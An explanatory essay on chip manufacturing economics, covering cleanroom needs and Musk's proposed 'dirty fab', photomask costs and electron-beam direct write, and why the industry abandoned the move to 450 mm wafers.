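Minimal Fab's engineers suspect that their wafers still pick up contamination while they wait between steps. JSAP's *13.4 Si系プロセス・Si系薄膜・MEMS・装置技術* (2024), a set of conference abstracts, describes a comparison of two ways to make five wafers. Finishing each wafer before starting the next took 202 hours, and taking all five through each step together took 285. Transistor current varied by 3.35% within a wafer in the first group and 3.48% in the second. The team attributes the difference partly to contamination during the longer waits, but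 that difference is too small to be conclusive with five wafers per group. The wafers that moved together also matched one another more closely.

The same team is developing a way to move wafers between tools in a vacuum. The space where the shuttle docks holds only a few cubic centimetres, so a pump can empty it in seconds. Vacuum transfer is much harder with large wafers. If a pod had a 30 by 40 cm door and a vacuum inside, the atmosphere would press on the door with a force equal to the weight of about 1.2 tonnes.

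### Musk's cigar

In January 2026, Musk said on the *Moonshots* podcast that modern fabs get cleanrooms wrong. He bet that Tesla would have a 2 nm fab in which he could eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar. Leong (2026), in *Musk Says Tesla Will Build A 2nm Dirty Fab*, explains that Musk wants to shrink the clean part of the factory to the equipment and keep wafers in sealed, nitrogen-filled containers throughout. Terafab, the Texas complex where he could try this, is still in early construction.

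damnang2, a pseudonymous chip engineer who has worked on yield at Samsung, replied that wafers must leave their pods to enter a tool, and that the surrounding air reaches them at that moment. This objection is wrong about normal operation in a modern fab, where the wafer passes through the tool's own filtered enclosure. damnang2 also says that whole fabs run at ISO 1 to 2, which doesn't fit the roadmap's figures for the room.

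A better objection from damnang2 is that organic vapours in the smoke can damage EUV mirrors and interfere with chemical processes. Chemical filters can remove such vapours, though smoke would wear them out faster. Kure and colleagues found that recirculating 80% of an enclosure's air through a chemical filter cut organic contamination by more than 90%. But a company can ban smoking at no cost, so the useful test is whether a 2 nm fab could work in the air of an ordinary, well-run factory.

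The hardest problem arises when a tool needs repair. 凤凰网 points out that an EUV scanner's light source sprays tin debris inside the machine, so crews must regularly stop the machine, open it, clean it and replace parts. Under the earlier assumptions, each square centimetre of an open chamber collects about four particles an hour in ISO 6 air and 3,600 in ISO 9 air. Crews can wipe the chamber, pump it out and run test wafers until the particle count falls, but a dirtier chamber takes longer to recover, and some particles may come loose weeks later.

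Moving the light source outside the scanner, as xLight plans to do, could reduce how often crews have to open the machine. It would not help with etching and deposition tools, whose chambers gather residue from the process. Hornbeck (2026) concludes in *Why does Elon Musk think he can eat cheeseburgers* that sealed carriers and local airflow can shrink the cleanest areas but won't eliminate cleanrooms.

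### Robots and repairs

A chamber opened for repair in an ISO 9 room fills with ISO 9 air, whether a technician or a robot opens it. Robots should still make repairs cleaner if people are the main source of particles, although robots also shed particles as their joints and cables wear. 凤凰网 reports that many observers expect Musk to use Tesla's Optimus robots for repairs, though he has said little about it.

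Robots would help more if the fab also did repairs in a clean, enclosed space. A crew could roll a small tent with its own air filters up to the tool, or remove a dirty module and take it to a clean workshop. People can already do both, but a robot could work in a tighter space and wouldn't need a gown or changing room.

A large fab has about 2,000 tools and 40,000 square metres of cleanroom, according to figures that damnang2 takes from the fab builder Exyte. If each tool has to be opened for one day a month, about 67 are open at any time. At 50 square metres per repair, the fab would still need around 3,400 square metres of clean repair space, or 8% of the original cleanroom. The repair rate and the floor area per repair are guesses, but they suggest a fab could make its cleanroom much smaller without eliminating it. Toolmakers would have to redesign many machines, because they now assume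 customers will open them in clean air.

### How much money and energy the cleanroom takes

凤凰网 puts the cleanroom at 10–15% or more of the cost of a fab, without giving a source. For the Texas plan, 10–15% would be $2.3–3.4 billion, or roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the budget for buildings and other property. This is a plausible upper limit on the saving. The fab would still need ultrapure water, process gases, exhaust treatment, cooling and power.

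The saving also limits how many extra defects a company could accept. If dropping the cleanroom cuts the capital cost by 10–15%, the fab can lose the same share of its working chips before the capital cost per chip rises. For an AI chip of 8 cm², that is an extra 0.013–0.020 fatal defects per square centimetre, or about 9–14 per 300 mm wafer, across all process steps combined. Even this allowance is too high if the supply of EUV scanners limits the industry's output, because cheaper buildings don't replace the lost chips.

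Energy savings could be large in older fabs. NEDO reports that in a Japanese fab with three cleanrooms of 2,000 square metres each, process tools used 15 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year and facilities used 35. Chillers and air handling accounted for 41% of the total, but not all of that could be saved, because chillers must remove the tools' heat with or without a cleanroom. The whole room was also kept at about ISO 4, much cleaner than an ISO 6 room around sealed pods, so fabs that already use pods would probably save less. The Minimal Fab Promotion Organization assumes a 96% energy saving for its roughly ¥1.2 billion system, but tiny wafers and tools could account for much of the saving.

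### Would the fab open sooner?

Installation can begin only when both the building and the tools are ready. Suppose a company orders its tools on the first day of the project, dropping the cleanroom saves six months on a new building, and converting an existing industrial hall takes 12 months. The next table shows the month in which the full tool set could be installed.

| Construction time and wait for the scarcest tools | New building with a cleanroom | New building without one | Existing hall without one |
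|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months, 18-month wait | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| 20 months, 18-month wait | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| 20 months, 30-month wait | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 36 months, 6-month wait | 36 | 30 | 12 |

Dropping the cleanroom would help where construction is slow, as in the Texas plan, but it would save little or no time where builders are fast or tools are scarce. damnang2 wrote in March 2026 that a company ordering a High-NA EUV scanner then would wait until 2028 at the earliest, and that other tools take six months to two years. Terafab's buyers have already asked some Japanese toolmakers to deliver within months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*, so its managers may expect tools to limit them more than construction does.

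Rapidus received its first EUV scanner 15 months after breaking ground on a fab that has a cleanroom. A company that takes three years to construct its building could gain more by building as fast as Rapidus than by eliminating the cleanroom, and building faster would add no new risk to yield.

Using an existing hall would save the most, but this is hard for a leading-edge fab. Exyte's 2,000 tools each need about 50 connections for power, gas, water and other services, or 100,000 in all, and scanners need very stable floors. A small line for an older process is a much better candidate because it has fewer connections, tolerates larger particles and can sometimes use tools that are available within months.

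### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be defect counts from a line that makes large chips in volume in an ordinary room. Without building such a line, a chipmaker could get part of the answer by letting the air in one section of a working fab fall from ISO 6 to ISO 8, running the same product there and elsewhere in the fab, and comparing the defects on each layer. The first wafers after each repair would matter most. If the dirtier section added fewer than about nine fatal defects per wafer over the whole process, the case for a much simpler building would be strong.

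Minimal Fab's engineers could run a useful test sooner by covering whole wafers with fine parallel wires and checking for breaks and short circuits. If 250 wafers in a row had neither, the engineers could be 95% confident that the line left fewer than 0.01 fatal defects per square centimetre for that pattern. AIST's line handled 5,000 wafers in a year, so it could make 250 in a few weeks, though only with wires at least about 500 nm wide.

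## Can chips be written without masks fast enough?

Minimal Fab could draw those test wires without a photomask, and Fab2 plans to draw much finer features with an electron beam. Almost every other fab needs a new set of masks for each chip design. Drawing the pattern directly, called direct write, avoids the cost of masks and the wait for them, but it is slow. An extreme ultraviolet scanner prints one layer of a whole AI chip in about a fifth of a second, while a beam has to draw the pattern piece by piece.

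### What a set of masks costs

A mask set has at least one mask for every patterned layer. SemiAnalysis' *the dark side of the semiconductor* puts the price of a set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for 90–45 nm processes, over $1 million at 28 nm, over $10 million at 7 nm and approaching $40 million at 3 nm. The table shows these prices divided by the number of chips in a run, using $300,000 for 90–45 nm.

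| Process | Mask set | Per chip, 100 chips | Per chip, 10,000 chips | Per chip, 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–45 nm | $300,000 | $3,000 | $30 | $0.30 |
| 28 nm | $1 million | $10,000 | $100 | $1 |
| 7 nm | $10 million | $100,000 | $1,000 | $10 |
| 3 nm | $40 million | $400,000 | $4,000 | $40 |

At Rapidus's planned price of $20,000 a wafer and 30 working chips per wafer, the silicon for a large AI chip costs about $670. A $40 million mask set would add 6% to that in a run of a million chips, but would make each chip seven times as expensive in a run of 10,000. The masks and the silicon would cost the same in a run of 60,000 chips, or 2,000 wafers.

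Customers with small orders therefore gain most from removing masks. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, gave an extreme example in a panel discussion published by Semiconductor Engineering, *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*. The US Air Force has 19 B-2 bombers, so upgrading the fleet's electronics would take 19 copies of a chip, plus spares. Spread over those 19 copies, a $1 million mask set would add more than $50,000 to the cost of each. On the same panel, Aki Fujimura, head of the mask-software company D2S, said that EUV is worth its cost at the leading edge because demand for AI processors is so large.

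Small customers can already avoid most of this cost by joining a shared run like wafer.space's. *Chipstitch* (Kim, Yarzada and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for shared prototype runs of $13,800 for 1 mm² at 28 nm and $23,000 for 1 mm² at 16 nm. Sharing works well for small circuits but not for AI chips. At the 28 nm price, an 800 mm² chip would cost $11 million, several times the price of a mask set. A chip that size also fills nearly all the area a scanner exposes at once, leaving no room for other customers' designs.

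Masks also make it more expensive to split production among small fabs. One fab with 50,000 wafer starts a month might need only one or two mask sets for a single AI chip, while 25 lines with 2,000 starts each would need 25 sets. If every extra set cost $40 million, the 24 extra sets would add about $53 to each chip made in the first year. Copies should cost less than the original set, because the mask maker prepares the data only once. The added cost is tolerable if the design stays the same for a year, but much less so if it changes every month.

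### How long masks take

Before anyone can make a mask, software has to adjust the design so that it prints correctly. Light blurs corners and makes neighbouring shapes affect each other, so the software distorts the shapes on the mask to compensate and adds tiny features that improve the image but don't print. A SemiWiki forum user writes that this preparation takes weeks or months for the most advanced chips, while making, inspecting and correcting the physical mask may take a few days.

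Lasers write most masks, and electron beams write the finest ones. Older electron-beam writers build the pattern from small rectangles, so a mask with more shapes takes longer. Multi-beam writers sweep a large array of beams across the whole mask and switch each beam on and off. Semiconductor Digest reports that these machines are now widely deployed and can write any shape in the same time. They take about 12 hours to write an average mask.

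EUV masks have generally taken longer than others. In a survey by the eBeam Initiative, an industry group, 70% of respondents expected that EUV masks in 2024 would still take longer than the most advanced masks for older scanners did at the time of the survey, according to TechInsights' *eBeam Initiative Survey Reports EUV Fueling Photomask Industry Growth*. Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market* reports that 88% of respondents to the 2025 survey expected purchases of multi-beam writers to rise over the next three years, and that respondents ranked mask writing as the top investment priority at the leading edge.

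Masks account for only a small part of the wait for a new chip. A mask shop can deliver the masks for the earliest layers first and make the rest while the wafers are moving through the fab. Andreas Olofsson, founder of the chip company Zero ASIC, said in an interview quoted on the SemiWiki forum that a new design might cost $10 million and take six months to come back from the foundry. Processing the wafers, at 1 to 1.5 days per layer, takes most of those six months.

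A mask writer's speed also gives a rough idea of how hard direct write is. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 exposures, each containing as much detail as a whole mask. A mask writer that takes 12 hours per mask would need 40 days to draw one layer on one wafer. An EUV scanner takes 16 seconds because the pattern is already on a mask, which a fab draws once and then copies thousands of times.

### Drawing with electrons

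Direct write starts with the same layout file used to make a mask. Software corrects the design for electrons that scatter sideways in the resist (the wafer's electron-sensitive coating) or bounce back from the silicon, then turns it into instructions for the beam. The coated wafer goes into a vacuum chamber, where the machine finds alignment marks from earlier layers by scanning the beam over them and measuring the electrons that scatter back.

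An electron gun produces the beam, and magnetic or electric lenses focus it to a spot a few nanometres wide. A blanker switches the beam off by pushing it aside into a barrier. Deflectors steer it across a small area, and a moving stage brings the next area underneath. The electrons change the resist chemically wherever they land, and the wafer then goes to a developer as usual.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Accelerating Innovation With An E-Beam Lithography System* points out that writing can begin as soon as a technician loads the design file. An engineer can also put a different version of the design on each part of the wafer. With masks, trying ten versions of one layer means buying ten masks or fitting several versions onto one mask.

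### Why a beam is slow

A resist needs a certain dose, the electric charge that lands on each square centimetre. The beam current needed to expose an area in a given time is

I = dose × area ÷ time

Exposing all 707 cm² of a 300 mm wafer takes 21 millicoulombs of charge at 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a typical dose for a sensitive resist. A one-nanoamp electron beam would need 245 days to deliver it. Exposing 100 wafers an hour, or one every 36 seconds, would require a current of 0.6 milliamps, about 600,000 times as much.

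| Area and beam current | One layer | 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole wafer, 1 nanoamp | 245 days | 54 years |
| Whole wafer, 0.6 milliamps | 36 seconds | 48 minutes |
| One 8 cm² chip, 1 nanoamp | 2.8 days | 222 days |
| One 8 cm² chip, 100 nanoamps | 40 minutes | 53 hours |

Real patterns cover only part of the surface, which shortens these times, but moving and aligning the wafer lengthens them. One good beam can easily write a single chip, but for several reasons it can't write a whole wafer at production speed.

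Electrons repel each other, so a beam with more current is harder to focus. In a column half a metre long, with electrons accelerated by 50,000 volts, a one-nanoamp beam has about 25 electrons in flight at once. At 0.6 milliamps there would be 15 million, and their repulsion would blur the spot until it was far larger than the features being written. Designers can reduce the blur with shorter columns and faster electrons, or by dividing the current among many separate beams.

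Faster electrons also deposit more heat in the wafer. At 50,000 volts, exposing the whole wafer deposits about 1,060 joules, enough to warm it by 12°C if nothing carries the heat away. The wafer would then expand by about 9 µm, thousands of times the alignment error that a leading-edge chip allows. Cooling and software can remove much of the resulting error, and a tenth of the voltage would deposit a tenth of the heat. But slower electrons spend longer near each other in the column, which increases the blur.

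A more sensitive resist would need less charge, but using fewer electrons would make the pattern more random, just as using fewer photons does. At 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a square 12 nm wide receives about 270 electrons, and the number varies randomly by about 6%, compared with 1.8% in the earlier EUV example. The real gap is smaller because the resist absorbs only some of the photons, but lowering the dose clearly isn't enough to make direct write fast.

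Mask makers already face this tradeoff. Fujimura expects the resist to limit the next generation of masks more than the writing machines, because resists fast enough for quick writing vary too much to form 15 nm features reliably. Another panellist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* says that the newest writing machines and resists can make features that small, but that the exposure takes a long time.

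The machine also needs data specifying where to fire. If it divides the wafer into squares 5 nm wide and uses one bit for each, a single layer contains 2.8 quadrillion bits, or about 350 terabytes. Writing the layer in 36 seconds requires sending 80 terabits a second, without errors, to switches inside a vacuum chamber. Compression can reduce the data sent to the machine, but the switches need the full stream.

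Donald Tennant, then a researcher at Bell Labs, summed up the combined effect in the late 1990s. Comparing many lithography methods, he found that the area written per hour falls roughly as the fifth power of the feature size:

throughput ∝ (smallest feature)⁵

Under Tennant's law, throughput is proportional to the fifth power of feature size, so halving the feature size cuts throughput to 1/32. The law describes how existing machines have performed and isn't an absolute limit, but physics explains most of it for an electron beam. Halving the width of each feature quadruples the number of features in a given area, and each needs the same number of electrons to limit random variation. That accounts for two of the five powers. A lens can also focus less current into a smaller spot, which accounts for another two to two and a half. Printing with a mask avoids this slowdown by producing billions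 of features at once, and machines with many beams are meant to do the same.

### Mapper and its successors

Mapper Lithography, a spin-off of Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, made the most serious attempt to write production wafers without masks. It began in 2000, according to Habr. Computable reports that it received €21.4 million in government support in 2010 and grew to about 270 employees.

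Mapper planned to split the output of one electron source into 13,260 beams. To expose ten wafers an hour, each beam would have to carry only about 4 nanoamps, which largely avoids the repulsion problem. In the design Wenxuecity (2024) describes, a chip had a light-sensitive switch for each beam, and each switch received its part of the pattern as pulses of light at 7.6 gigabits a second. That adds up to about 100 terabits a second for the full machine. Mapper planned to sell the machines in clusters of ten, which together would have exposed about 100 wafers an hour.

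The FLX-1200, a machine built in 2015, had 1,326 beams and wrote one wafer an hour for a 28 nm process. According to Wenxuecity, TSMC tried the technology and abandoned it because it was too slow. Having many beams also made it harder to keep the pattern uniform. On a prototype, differences between groups of beams made the widths of 60 nm lines vary by about ±8 nm.

Mapper's main investor, Arthur del Prado, died in 2016. prog.world's *Mapper* reports that the company assembled a second machine in 2018 but then lost its funding. It went bankrupt on 28 December 2018. ASML bought its intellectual property and offered jobs to its staff, and the researchers who accepted moved to ASML's own projects. Mapper ran out of money before building the planned machine, so the bankruptcy alone doesn't prove that the machine was impossible. But after 18 years, Mapper was still at a tenth of its planned speed.

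The American equipment maker KLA tried a different design called REBL, for reflective electron-beam lithography, with funding from DARPA. Its engineers aimed a broad beam of electrons at a chip with about a million electrodes. Each electrode either reflected electrons towards the wafer or absorbed them, so the chip worked like a mask that could change its pattern many times a second. KLA hoped to write several wafers an hour but never brought the machine to market.

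Multibeam, a Californian company that David Lam founded in 2010, has chosen an easier market. Its new machine, the MBX, has about 18 miniature columns, each with one beam and its own controls, which all write at the same time while the wafer moves. LaPedus reports in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* that the machine can draw features of 30 nm or less on wafers of up to 300 mm, compared with 80 nm on 200 mm wafers for its predecessor. Multibeam says the MBX is ten times as productive as a single-beam machine.

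The company has not published a rate in wafers per hour. A single-beam machine writing with 100 nanoamps would need 59 hours to expose a full 300 mm wafer at the dose used above, and a machine ten times as fast would need about six hours. Both would be slower than Mapper's one wafer an hour or SecureFoundry's claimed 0.44 wafers an hour, though many patterns for packaging or photonics are sparse and would take much less time.

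SkyWater, an American foundry, has received a Multibeam system, and National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan has ordered an MBX for shipment in 2027. Converge Digest's *Multibeam Raises $31M for its Expand E-Beam Lithography* reports that Onto Innovation and Lam Capital led the company's latest funding round. Multibeam aims the machine at advanced packaging, photonics, quantum computing and chips with individual security codes, rather than leading-edge processors. Multibeam's *MBX-300* presents faster learning as the main reason to buy the machine. That is believable for products whose designs change often, and the machine doesn't have to match a scanner's output for it to be true.

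### Writing or changing only a few layers

A fab can print most layers with masks and use beams to write only the layers that differ between customers. If each Mapper machine wrote one wafer an hour for 500 hours a month, a fab starting 2,000 wafers a month would need 320 machines to write all 80 layers but only eight to write two. A beam can also add small cuts to regular lines that a scanner has already printed. If the cuts covered 5% of the wafer, the beam would have to deliver only a twentieth of the charge needed to expose the whole wafer.

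Another approach still uses masks but changes as few as possible for each new design. Chipmakers did this in the early 2000s with structured ASICs, chips with a standard set of circuits that customers adapted by changing only the wiring. Sandia National Laboratories' *ViArray* (2021) describes a radiation-hardened version, in which the customer's design determines the vertical connections between metal layers. Because Sandia has already qualified the underlying circuits, a new design costs less to develop and is ready sooner.

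Taalas, a Toronto start-up, applies a similar idea to AI. Its chips store a finished model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, directly in the circuits, so each chip can run only that model, though it allows some fine-tuning. Taalas's co-founder Ljubisa Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the company's first product runs the small language model Llama 3.1 8B nearly ten times faster than the best alternative and uses a tenth of the power. He adds that the chip stores the weights at low precision, which makes the model's answers somewhat worse.

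The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reports that changing the AI model on a Taalas chip requires changing two metal layers. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that the chip has over 100 layers in total. If all masks cost the same and a full set costs $10 million, two new masks cost about $200,000. For a run of 10,000 chips, the mask cost is then $20 a chip, compared with $1,000 for a full set.

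The Next Platform writes that a customer can go from model weights to working cards in two months, and Bajic also says that Taalas can turn a new model into hardware in that time. But SiliconANGLE says two months is the time to tape-out, when a designer sends the finished design to the fab, so manufacturing would still follow. At the usual pace, a wafer with 100 layers takes at least 100 days to make from blank silicon. Two months to a working card is therefore plausible only if TSMC rushes the wafers or keeps partly finished ones in stock and adds the model's layers later.

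A stock of part-finished wafers would shorten the wait for a new design without a new lithography machine. It wouldn't increase the fab's output, because every wafer would still need all its layers. Direct write would add little, because two masks are cheap. A $10 million machine that ran 30,000 hours over five years at one wafer an hour would cost $333 per exposure, or $667 for two layers. By that measure, it would be cheaper than $200,000 worth of masks only for runs of fewer than 300 wafers.

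Taalas's design also suits a country or company short of advanced equipment, because the chip is made on TSMC's 6 nm process and needs neither stacked memory nor advanced packaging, two of the usual bottlenecks. But the chip measures 815 mm² and holds only 8 billion weights. The planned next generation would hold 20 billion, so a model with a trillion weights would need 50 chips, all of which could become obsolete when a better model came out. AMD evidently thinks the idea has a future. It agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and plans to combine the technology with its own AI processors (AMD, 2026). *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports that the deal closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on meeting certain conditions.

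### The first chip and the millionth

Direct write can save time on a first chip. Making physical masks takes at least a few days, and mask-specific preparation can take much longer. A 100-nanoamp beam could write all 80 layers of one large chip in just over two days, although the finest layers would need a weaker beam and more time. Direct write also saves time whenever engineers correct the design, and at 3 nm each correction could otherwise cost millions of dollars in new masks.

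For large volumes, the machines are again compared by wafers an hour per dollar. The next table uses Wenxuecity's price of about $10 million for a Mapper machine and assumes that the planned version would have cost the same. The rate for an immersion scanner, the machine that prints the finest layers at 28 nm, comes from ASML's figure of over 6,000 wafers a day, which is repeated in the equipment catalogue eTesters. The scanner's price is approximate.

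| Machine | Price | Wafers an hour | Wafers an hour per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | $235 million | 220 | 0.94 |
| Immersion scanner | About $80 million | 250 | 3.1 |
| Mapper, as built | $10 million | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mapper, as planned | $10 million | 10 | 1 |

The planned machine would have processed slightly more wafers per dollar than an EUV scanner. But Mapper designed it for 28 nm chips, where its main competitor was the immersion scanner, which processes about three times as many wafers per dollar.

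Now suppose a company wants a million large AI chips with 20 EUV layers, at 30 working chips per wafer. It needs about 667,000 exposures. One scanner working 500 hours a month takes six months, and the company may also wait up to two months for masks. The scanner and a mask set together cost $275 million. To finish the millionth chip just as soon for the same money, direct-write machines would need

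165 wafers an hour ÷ $275 million = 0.6 wafers an hour per $1 million

If the masks took only ten days, the threshold would be about 0.8. For much longer runs it approaches the scanner's 0.94, or 1.2 if the scanner costs $180 million, the lower price that LaPedus gives. These thresholds leave out each machine's other costs, which would add up to more for a large number of slow machines.

The machine Mapper built reached one-sixth of the lowest speed threshold. If it could have printed EUV's finest features at that speed, $275 million worth of these machines would have stayed ahead of the EUV scanner for the first 8,000 to 47,000 chips, depending on how long the scanner had to wait for masks. They would then have needed four years to reach a million chips.

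But the FLX-1200 wrote patterns for 28 nm chips, whose densest lines are about 45 nm wide. By Tennant's law, writing 13 nm features would be about 500 times slower. The same $275 million would produce around 80 chips during a two-month wait for masks, which might be enough to test a new design but not to add useful capacity. Throughput per dollar would have to improve 3,000 to 4,000 times to reach the threshold. Tennant's law is only a rough guide, and a better design might beat it, but even if the law overstates the slowdown tenfold, throughput per dollar would still have to improve several hundred times.

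A shortage of EUV scanners would lower these thresholds. An automated industry could also make electron columns much more cheaply than today's small companies do, since the columns are small and identical and chip-making methods can produce many of their parts. But at Mapper's speed, adjusted for the finer features, replacing one EUV scanner would take about 110,000 machines. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost $11 billion, and the fab would need room for them all.

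## Why the move to 450-millimetre wafers was abandoned

Chipmakers have usually looked for savings in larger equipment rather than in smaller machines and lines. George (2009), in *Understanding the Effects of Larger Wafers on the Global Semiconductor Equipment Supply*, counted eight increases in wafer size in the industry's first 60 years. The next would have been from 300 mm to 450 mm. Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed on it in 2008, but the effort had collapsed by the start of 2017. Fabs kept growing, so the cause must have been something other than a general limit on size.

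### Why a larger wafer makes cheaper chips

A wafer's area grows with the square of its diameter, so a 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, and a 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one. A robot takes about as long to move a large wafer as a small one, and most deposition, etching and cleaning tools treat the whole surface at once. If a bigger version of such a tool takes the same time per wafer and costs less than 2.25 times as much, each chip becomes cheaper.

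Larger wafers also lose less at the edge, where the round wafer cuts off rectangular chips. A common estimate of the number of whole chips of area A on a wafer of diameter d is

N = πd² ÷ (4A) − πd ÷ √(2A)

| Chip | 200 mm wafer | 300 mm wafer | 450 mm wafer | Gain, 200 to 300 mm | Gain, 300 to 450 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 270 | 640 | 1,490 | 2.4 times | 2.3 times |
| 8 cm² (large AI chip) | 24 | 65 | 164 | 2.7 times | 2.5 times |

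Lithography gains least from larger wafers, because a scanner exposes one small rectangle at a time, and a wafer with 2.25 times the area has about 2.25 times as many rectangles. The only saving is in loading and aligning fewer wafers. In a 2008 talk covered by the trade editor Pete Singer, Dan Hutcheson, president of VLSI Research, said that scanners had printed 100 wafers an hour at 200 mm and that planners had expected only 50–60 at 300 mm. That would have been 13–35% more silicon an hour. The machines actually reached 150 wafers an hour, but probably because they had become faster, which would have helped with 200 mm wafers too.

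Chiang Shang-yi, who led research and development at TSMC, recalls ASML telling the company that 450 mm wafers would save nothing in lithography (*Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang*, Computer History Museum, 2022). Larger wafers would therefore add few AI chips when EUV scanners limit the industry's output, however much they saved at other steps.

### The expected saving

ISMI, the manufacturing arm of the research consortium Sematech, estimated the savings from 450 mm wafers. George gives the breakdown:

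| Cost | Share of total at 300 mm | Increase in cost | Increase in output | Change per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 50% | 1.3 times | 2.3 times | −45% |
| Utilities and maintenance | 19% | 1.3 times | 2.3 times | −45% |
| Blank wafers | 7% | 5.5 times | 2.3 times | +135% |
| Labour and other materials | 24% | 1.3 times | 2.3 times | −45% |
| Total | 100% | 1.6 times | 2.3 times | −32% |

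George considers the equipment figure somewhat optimistic. It is also a single figure for all tools. If scanners made up a quarter of equipment spending and brought no saving, the total saving would fall from 32% to about 26%. According to Cadence, Scotten Jones's cost model showed a saving of 20–25%.

Hutcheson was suspicious of all such forecasts. He said that planners had started from a 30% saving for each of the 200 mm, 300 mm and 450 mm programmes, and that a fab with 500 tools, each with ten main uncertainties, has 5,000 sources of error. The count overstates the problem, because independent errors largely cancel. But an error doesn't cancel if it affects every tool in the same direction, such as assuming that all of them will cost only 30% more.

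### What the 300 mm transition cost and saved

The industry agreed on 300 mm wafers in 1995 and planned to start production in 1998. Jones (2009), in *Status and trends in 300mm manufacturing*, writes that Siemens and Motorola built the first fab, and that two years passed before a second was running. The industry first processed more silicon on 300 mm wafers than on 200 mm wafers in the second quarter of 2008, 13 years after the agreement.

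Toolmakers paid to develop the machines, while chipmakers paid to test and qualify them. VLSI Research put the development cost at $11.6 billion for 300 mm, compared with $1.3 billion for 200 mm. Some of the increase was unavoidable. For example, fabs needed automated transport because a full pod of 300 mm wafers was too heavy for people to carry safely all day.

Much of the rest was wasted. The organisations managing the change asked toolmakers to design for a process generation that was nearly out of date. According to Castellano (2010), lithography companies spent their money on 200 mm machines for that generation instead, so the first 300 mm tool set was too incomplete to build a fab with. The Asian financial crisis then delayed orders, and by the time chipmakers wanted to buy, they needed tools for a finer process, so toolmakers had to design most of the equipment twice. In March 1998,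 Hutcheson estimated in TechInsights' newsletter *The Chip Insider* (now on Chip History's site) that toolmakers had already spent $4.4 billion, most of it wasted.

Chipmakers even disagreed about how many wafers each pod should hold. Most wanted to keep 25, but Motorola, which made a wider mix of products, wanted 13 so that it could respond to customers faster. Toolmakers had to support both.

The move from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers worked for chipmakers. Jones estimates that equipment for a 300 mm fab costs about 60% as much as equipment for a 200 mm fab with the same output of chips. Intel said it had saved $4 billion on capacity by the end of 2003. Hutcheson said that cycle times had also fallen, from 8–12 weeks to 4–8 weeks, although better automation and scheduling may have contributed more to this than the larger wafer.

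The chipmakers' saving on equipment would have been lost revenue for toolmakers. If the equipment for a given output cost 60% as much, chipmakers would have to add capacity 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6) to bring equipment sales back to their old level. With the industry growing at 14% a year, as it had before 2000, that would take about four years. Growth had since slowed to around 6% a year, and at that rate it would take about nine years.

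### From agreement to collapse

On 5 May 2008, Intel, Samsung and TSMC jointly set a target of 2012 for a first 450 mm pilot line (TSMC, 2008). SEMI, the equipment industry's association, expected the move to cost $25 billion. Hutcheson thought $5–10 billion was possible with good management, but he had also calculated that repeating the 300 mm trend would cost toolmakers over $100 billion (Design & Reuse, *450-mm*).

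George compared the toolmakers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. If every toolmaker refused to develop 450 mm tools, they could all keep selling larger numbers of 300 mm ones. If only some developed them, those companies could take their rivals' customers, provided that together they could supply a complete tool set. If they all did, total sales would shrink and the weakest companies would fail. George still thought the change would benefit the equipment industry in the long run by leaving fewer, healthier companies.

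Intel, Samsung, TSMC, IBM and GlobalFoundries formed a consortium in Albany, New York, with support from the state. In July 2012, ASML (2012) announced that Intel would pay it €553 million to speed up 450 mm development, with the aim of having prototype scanners by 2015, and would also buy some of its shares. McLellan (2014) reports in *The State of 450mm Wafers. And Intel Gossip* that the consortium, its members and their suppliers had 41 tools by the end of 2013, and that the consortium planned volume production for 2018 or 2019.

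TSMC had already changed its mind by then. Chiang recalls that in about March 2013 he advised Morris Chang, TSMC's founder and chief executive, to stop promoting 450 mm. Chang sent him to consult toolmakers. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research opposed the move to 450 mm, and Tokyo Electron refused to see him. Chang held at least ten internal meetings before he agreed to stop.

In July 2013, ASML brought Intel, Samsung and TSMC together in a private room at a trade show in San Francisco. By the account of TSMC's Chiang, Intel's Bill Holt urged everyone to contribute. Chiang answered that TSMC's priority was advanced technology, and Holt walked out. Samsung's representatives said nothing. ASML paused its 450 mm work that November and moved the staff to other projects. Its *Annual Report 2013* describes the pause as "following our customers' decision".

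Intel cut back its 450 mm effort in 2014, and TSMC left the consortium two years later, according to Xebec. McGrath reported in *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (2017) that the consortium had quietly wound down its work. Hutcheson told McGrath that 450 mm was probably dead for another five to ten years.

### Who or what stopped it

Toolmakers' opposition doesn't explain why the programme faltered in 2013. They had good reason to resist, since they were still recovering the cost of the move to 300 mm, but they had opposed 450 mm since 2008 and were delivering tools anyway. Intel had also agreed to pay part of ASML's costs.

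Weak demand explains the timing even less well. Intel reportedly pulled back because its fabs were underused and a building at its Fab 42 site was empty, but by then TSMC had withdrawn its support and ASML had paused its 450-millimetre work. Weak demand better explains why nobody restarted the work. According to DV Hardware, Hutcheson told reporters that chipmakers needed little extra silicon because they were still fitting more circuits into the same area.

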